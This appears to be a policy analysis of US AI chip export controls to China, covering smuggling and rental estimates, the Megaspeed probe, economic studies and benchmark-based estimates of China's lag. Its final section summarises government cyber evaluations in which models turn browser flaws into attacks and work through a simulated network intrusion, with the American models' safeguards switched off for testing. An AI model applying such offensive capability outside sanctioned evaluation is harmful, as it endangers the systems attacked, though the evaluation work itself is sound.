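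The public data support only part of that estimate. The customs code covers ordinary servers too, so some of the $11 billion is probably legal trade. Licensed H200s also widen the 75-fold gap, because they travel from Taiwan to China through the United States. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that $2.5 billion of servers need over 100 megawatts, so $11 billion of them would need something like 440 megawatts, far less than 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, from SemiAnalysis's private sources, and from chips re-exported from the United States, which the firm believes is the largest route. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check them, and the firm has a commercial interest in the attention they get.

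Other researchers have found smaller amounts in the same kind of records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 individual shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months. These cases are better documented than the national totals, but the 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

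### Prosecutions and estimates of the total

In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers went to a front company and that brokers moved most of them on to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. The reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed over 100 megawatts to run the servers, and Grunewald points out that all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

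Other cases are much smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty in a case involving about 10,000 chips.

Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diversion and got 282,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from the Super Micro case. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. To estimate the total, Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion, and a range of 10% to 80%. Its median estimate of the total was 530,000 H100-equivalents. A detection rate of 10% implies a total eight times as large as a rate of 80% does, so the estimate depends more on this guess than on any court case.

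Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. It follows CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock on offer implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI estimated 700,000 H100-equivalents with this method, and 660,000 when it combined this method with the first.

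| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, roughly 1.1 to 2 million H100-equivalents | None given |

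The first three estimates overlap partly because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. News of the Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI reached a higher total mainly because it assumed that smugglers had switched to the more powerful Blackwell chips.

SemiAnalysis's figure looks less extreme given the extra year. Epoch AI's 660,000 plus the 550,000 implied by the 2026 customs data is about 1.2 million, near the low end of the range that 1.5 gigawatts could represent.

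Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Grunewald notes that the company disputes this. Researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These traces are weak evidence of smuggling, because a model trained on Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably have them too.

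### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China, which it denies. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. In an audit at the US government's request, Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the rest in other warehouses, but it has not said how many. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

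The 50,000 disputed chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If Nvidia did find them all, the total falls to 171,000, a possibility that Epoch AI's model includes.

If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, the sales may have needed a licence even if every chip is still in Malaysia. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. The loan makes it harder to treat Megaspeed as an independent Singaporean rental company, though it doesn't make Alibaba the owner.

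The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took the lead, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). House Democrats have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and that Commerce stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

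Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. In his opening statement, he said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observed that the new wording would remain true even if investigators proved diversion.

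Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang conceded at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to help detect smuggled chips, though Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. His concession settles whether smuggling happens, which Nvidia had long disputed, but does not show how many chips are smuggled.

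The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Legal rental and its scale

BIS did not treat rental as an export, but it could have attached conditions on rental to its licences for chips going abroad. It rarely did so. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests three reasons. Rental kept Chinese customers dependent on American technology, it might let US intelligence agencies see what those customers were doing, and cutting it off was a threat that Washington could use only once.

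The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, INF Tech's cluster is more than seven times the limit BIS set in November 2026, and Tencent's is about 50 times if all the chips are in one place or linked.

Nobody publishes the total. ChinaTalk reached its figure of 1.03 million H100-equivalents by adding up known projects and then allowing for undiscovered ones. The most uncertain of the known projects is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, then subtracted chips in China, chips owned by companies that don't rent any out, and chips reserved for American laboratories. This left about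 9 million that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. Reported deals add up to 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably near that. Both estimates depend on what journalists have discovered, so a large unreported contract would be missing from either.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that delay was not the obstacle and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad mattered more. The reader is probably right about delay, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, and a few extra milliseconds between the engineers and the data centre make little difference. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia.

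### The first weeks of the November rule

Suppliers reacted before the government had punished anyone. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. If the halt covers every customer, it goes further than the rule, which exempts American companies that file monthly reports. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Nanos and colleagues also relay reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

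These companies have reason to expect stricter rules. On 20 November President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. No figures yet show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, and some may be using up their contracts.

Chinese companies could also move to data centres in the United States. A sale to an American data centre is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, so BIS has little control over who uses the chips. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict both.

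### How much smuggling and rental add

ChinaTalk counts 1.36 million H100-equivalents of legally imported and Chinese-made chips. Its median estimate for smuggling would add a third to that and its median for rental three quarters, together slightly more than doubling China's computing power. The lowest plausible figures for both would add 58%. With ChinaTalk's highest figure for rental and Epoch AI's highest for smuggling, China would have three and a half times as much computing power as legal and domestic chips alone provide.

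The United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents, so counting smuggled and rented chips at the median estimates reduces China's shortage from about tenfold to fivefold. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, and both countries' training runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year, the smaller shortage shortens China's expected delay from almost nine months to six. This assumes that China's methods are as good as America's and that Chinese laboratories can use smuggled and rented chips as effectively as their own. The second assumption is generous to China, since Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters.

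The United States can end China's use of rented chips much more easily than its use of smuggled ones. If every foreign operator cut off its Chinese customers when the November rule's grace period ends in February, China would lose access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The smuggled chips would stay in China even if investigators found out how they got there.

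## What economic studies find about the effects of the controls

Smuggling and rental have weakened the controls but not cancelled them, so American companies have still lost sales and Chinese companies have had reason to build substitutes. *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes the worry that the controls backfire by costing American companies the revenue they need to stay ahead and speeding up Chinese innovation. bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) treated a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as proof of this. The study is good evidence that American suppliers lost money, but much weaker evidence that the controls failed.

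### The losses of American suppliers

For the New York Fed study *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions that BIS had put on the Entity List or two similar lists. They used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of these organizations. They then compared each affected supplier with companies in the same industry and size group that also exported to China but had no listed customers. If the two groups followed similar trends before the listing and diverged afterwards, the listing is the likely cause of the divergence.

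Affected suppliers also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with them and starting at least 60% fewer new ones. The suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed company, or that BIS would list those customers next.

The suppliers did not shift their sales to other markets. In the three years after a listing, their total number of customers fell, the number in the United States stayed the same, and the share in Europe and allied Asian countries did not rise. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar companies. Banks made them fewer term loans (loans of a fixed sum for a fixed period) and charged them higher interest. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

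Within days, the shares of the 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues did not weigh the $130 billion cost against any security benefit. They also found that suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the controls were meant to make them do. Their share-price data end in 2022, so they cover few effects of the country-wide chip rules and none of the boom in demand for AI chips that followed ChatGPT. That boom matters because Nvidia has had other buyers waiting, while a company that makes telecoms parts may find no buyer to replace Huawei.

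### Research and sales at Chinese companies

The best evidence that controls encourage Chinese innovation comes from a study of an older rule. In 2006 BIS published a draft list of civilian goods with military uses whose export to China it planned to control, and in 2007 it dropped some of them from the final list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped goods.

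Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so imports from other countries filled only part of the gap. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded most strongly, increasing their related patent applications by 361%. This increase is so large partly because few of them had applied for such patents before. The share of suppliers applying for any rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

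The comparison is clever but imperfect, because BIS did not choose the dropped goods at random. It considered their military usefulness, how much American companies exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere. A patent also doesn't show that a company can make the product it lost access to. The 2007 rule left foreign companies freer to sell to China than the chip rules do, because the chip rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology.

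Studies of the Entity List have less consistent findings. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched listed companies with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. After listing, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when weighted by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, so losing contacts may have mattered more than losing goods. Companies without such contacts seem to have patented somewhat more, as do companies in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned ones.

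For research spending, the results disagree outright:

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which covers manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges, reports that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after a company joined the Entity List.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the list with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either research spending or research intensity.

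Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise simply because sales fall. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies outside it. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. If a company lost 58% of its revenue and kept its research budget unchanged, its research intensity would more than double.

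The companies seldom appeared close to bankruptcy, but that is partly because of how the sample was built. BIS had listed 1,227 Chinese companies, but Albertson and colleagues could use only those with at least three years of accounts after BIS listed them, which would exclude any company that collapsed in the first year. Their estimate of lost revenue may also be too high for China as a whole. A company on the list can move its business to a new subsidiary, and its customers can switch to a Chinese rival. Both count as losses in the data, although China keeps the business.

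Share prices suggest that some of it did stay in China. When BIS listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% and its Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%, according to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. The same study found more innovation among the Chinese suppliers, mainly state-owned ones, and less among the American suppliers. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that it was mostly private companies that responded to the 2007 rule. The difference may be because the Chinese state now directs more of the search for substitutes.

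Together, the studies support a modest version of the claim that the controls backfire. The controls hurt the companies they target and help some of those companies' Chinese suppliers. It is unclear whether Chinese research as a whole gains.

### How Nvidia lost the Chinese market

Nvidia's annual reports show that its sales in China, including Hong Kong, fell some time after the controls began. The figures are for years ending in January, and the last two rows count only data-centre chips sold under licence.

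| Period | Sales in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Nvidia's sales in China nearly tripled in the first two full years after the October 2022 controls, thanks to the A800 and H800, two chips it made for the Chinese market. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. Nvidia was faster because it builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture, so it could make the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. Both Chinese versions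 were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were legal. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but they didn't change it until October 2023.

The American ban on the H20 in April 2025 cut off most of the remaining sales. After Washington reversed the ban that summer, Chinese officials reportedly asked large internet companies to justify buying H20s instead of domestic chips. They reportedly then told the companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, and later barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Huang said that month that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

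The same thing happened with the much stronger H200. Washington allowed ten approved Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, or a million in total, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Beijing let in only a small part of that even though, as AsiaOne reports, Chinese companies' demand for computing power was growing.

Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, gave no reason for ending the shipments. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the latest loss is due to Beijing's restrictions and how much to Nvidia's own choice.

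Losing the Chinese market has not visibly weakened Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026 its revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. It might have earned more with full access to China, but shortages of memory and packaging limited how many chips it could make, and it can often sell the chips it doesn't sell in China to buyers elsewhere. If demand elsewhere collapsed, the loss of China would start to hurt Nvidia.

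### Chinese chips made with foreign machines

Chinese designers have taken up much of the business that Nvidia lost. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Huawei does not publish separate revenue for its Ascend chips. Both companies have grown partly because of the American ban and partly because of the Chinese government's instructions to buy Chinese chips.

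The factories behind these chips still depend on imported machines. ASML's sales in China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when they made up 36% of its revenue, according to its annual reports. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, about two fifths of the world total, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of that was stockpiling ahead of new restrictions, and much of it went to factories for ordinary chips. But China would not have needed to buy so much foreign equipment if it had already replaced it with its own.

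Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern across many industries. Companies outside the United States that supplied listed Chinese customers saw their revenue rise after the listing, especially if they were based in allied countries. So part of what American suppliers lost went to America's allies, and the controls did less harm to China than to the American companies. This finding supports coordinating controls with allies at least as much as it supports having no controls.

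The Chinese government wants to end the chip industry's dependence on foreign suppliers. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. The government has since reportedly required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. Such rules guarantee Chinese equipment makers customers even where their products are worse than foreign ones.

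### The arguments for selling and for restricting

Huang argues that the United States should compete for Chinese customers. In April 2026 he said on a podcast that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His reasoning depends on software as much as on chips. Programmers who learn Nvidia's tools write code that works best on Nvidia's hardware, which keeps later customers from switching. If half the world's AI developers learn Huawei's tools instead, Huawei could eventually sell complete systems in other countries too. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though it may still be right.

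Gregory Allen of CSIS draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks the chips that Chinese laboratories bought during the year when the A800 and H800 could be sold to China show that the first rules had a loophole, but are little evidence of what tighter rules would do. In his view, controls can at best slow China down, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips. He considers both exceedingly difficult.

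McGuire disputes Huang's premise that Huawei would fill the gap left by the controls, because even in McGuire's high scenario, Huawei's output shrinks relative to Nvidia's. He argues that Huawei is unlikely to take over markets in the rest of the world if it can't supply China, and that Washington should therefore keep the controls.

Much of this dispute depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or of parts. It is currently short of parts, above all memory, and sells whatever it can make, so more Nvidia chips in China would take few sales from it this year. They could still slow its growth later, because memory makers and toolmakers invest more when they expect their customers to have no foreign alternative. Huang's argument is therefore stronger over ten years than over two.

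Nvidia's experience in 2025 and 2026 also weakens Huang's case. The US government twice allowed chip sales to China to resume, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out both times. Huang could reply that, because of the controls, China had already decided not to rely on American suppliers. If so, lifting the controls now will not restore Nvidia's old market there.

### Why no study settles the dispute

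China began trying to make its own chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, set a target of making 70% of core components and materials domestically within ten years. Its 2017 AI strategy called for major breakthroughs by 2025. Some of the progress that critics blame on the controls would presumably have happened anyway, but nobody can observe how China would have developed without them.

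Comparing companies on the Entity List with others solves only part of this problem. It removes the effect of a national subsidy that helps every chip company equally. But if the Chinese government gives a company extra money because the United States has listed it, the estimate combines the effect of the listing with the effect of the money. The chip rules of October 2022 are even harder to study because they applied to all of China at once, so there is no similar group of Chinese AI companies that could still buy A100s freely.

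The studies measure share prices, sales, jobs, research spending and patents, but not how much the controls delayed Chinese AI models. The controls could strengthen Huawei as a business and still slow Chinese AI if Huawei's extra chips come later or in smaller numbers than the Nvidia chips they replace.

As a rough calculation, suppose Nvidia sold China a million H200s a year for three years and Beijing let them in. China would gain about three million H100-equivalents. For the sales to leave China with no more computing power in the end, they would have to reduce Huawei's later production by the same amount. That is 17% to 25% of the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2030 if Chinese memory production goes very well. The loss could be spread over several years, so it isn't impossible. But China would have the Nvidia chips years earlier, and its laboratories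 could use them in the meantime to train models and improve their methods.

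## What model tests show about the gap between countries

Tests of AI models come closer than studies of companies to measuring how far the controls have set China back, but estimates of China's lag based on these tests have ranged from two months to a year in 2026. Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use and how to convert scores into months of lag.

### From test scores to months

A test, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or faults in a program. To get a lag, analysts first combine many tests into one scale of ability. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the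 task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The analyst then looks up when the best American model first reached the ability of today's best Chinese model.

On this scale, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. Suppose American models triple their odds every six months, and a Chinese model released in January 2026 is exactly as able as the American model of July 2025. Their scores on two invented tests might look like this:

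| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| American, January 2025 | 90% | 10% |
| American, July 2025 | 96.4% | 25% |
| American, January 2026 | 98.8% | 50% |
| Chinese, January 2026 | 96.4% | 25% |

The Chinese model is six months behind on both tests, but it trails by 2.4 percentage points on the easy one and 25 on the hard one. This happens with real tests too. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the hacking tests people first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so those tests didn't show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks.

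Some well-known figures for the gap are percentages, such as the 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). Percentages are hard to interpret when they compare points on an ability scale, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as on a Celsius thermometer. In April 2026, of two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 was 4% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 37% below it on CAISI's. The 4% and 37% gaps correspond to lags of about six and eight months.

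### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 and published the results in May. It used nine tests in five fields:

| Field | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
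| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% |

V4 was at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four tests. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 should solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older.

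The eight-month gap depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each field the same weight, so the single hacking test and the single reasoning test count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth. These are the three tests on which V4 did badly, and they carry half the weight although they are only a third of the tests. They are still worth taking seriously, because strong models score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, which can hardly tell them apart.

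DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek reportedly estimated a longer lag of three to six months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them because V4 did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so mistakes in running V4 are unlikely to explain its poor results.

Private tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't repeat them or check whether the questions are fair. Outside checks matter more than usual here because CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which runs the export controls.

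CAISI compared V4's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Because CAISI left out American models that cost much more per token, its comparison can't show how much their users would save by switching to V4. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes such a comparison for hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28.

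### Four months or eight

The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, which is how long it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

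Four months is half of CAISI's figure, but some of the difference may come from how the lag is measured. Developers release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely has an American counterpart with exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. An analyst can count from the next better American model, which makes the lag look shorter; count from the next worse one, which makes it look longer; or compare smooth trend lines, which scaling01 prefers.

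Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and GPT-5 had scored 150 in August. K2.6 was therefore five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro and eight months behind counting from GPT-5. For the third method, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. K2.6 was 6.6 points below GPT-5.5, released the same week, which makes

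6.6 / 14 × 12 = 5.7 months

For its figures up to 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This is close to counting from the release of the next better American model. If Epoch AI used the same method for 2026, four months is a low estimate. The average gap in that period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate.

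These lags are close to the six to nine months that China's chip shortage alone would produce if its methods were as good as American ones. But a smaller shortage combined with slightly worse methods could also produce a lag of this size, so the match is weak evidence that chips are the cause.

### From near parity to a wider gap

On some measures, China almost caught up with the United States during the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models complete programming tasks over many steps.

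Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key tests, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Analysts told Shen, in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), that it could narrow the gap within "weeks". After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell to about 3%. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, estimated China's lag at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

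American estimates varied more. A CNAS report put China three to 12 months behind, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) named "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. These descriptions are compatible, because a model can be many months behind and still be good enough for most customers.

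By the end of November, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could widen to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-developing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). The nine-month figure is a possible future lag, not a new measurement.

The gap also widened on an index of general ability published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In January, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader. On 8 December, the gap was 18 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47.

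Part of the change came from the new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agentic tasks (the two categories overlap). Chinese models are weaker at both. But the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, apparently without another change of version, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

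The gap in points can widen without the lag in months growing, because each month of lag equals more points when the American frontier advances faster. At a rate of 7 points in little over a month, 18 points would be about three months of progress, although a burst of new releases probably made that rate faster than usual. A growing lag in months would support the theory that AI-accelerated research helps the leader pull away from its followers, but the December scores aren't yet enough to show that the lag is growing.

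### Official tests since May

CAISI has published no comparison across all five fields since its evaluation of V4, and later official results cover only hacking. The office, recently renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome is running an attacker's own code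 on the target. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did not achieve it for any.

The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results with those models.

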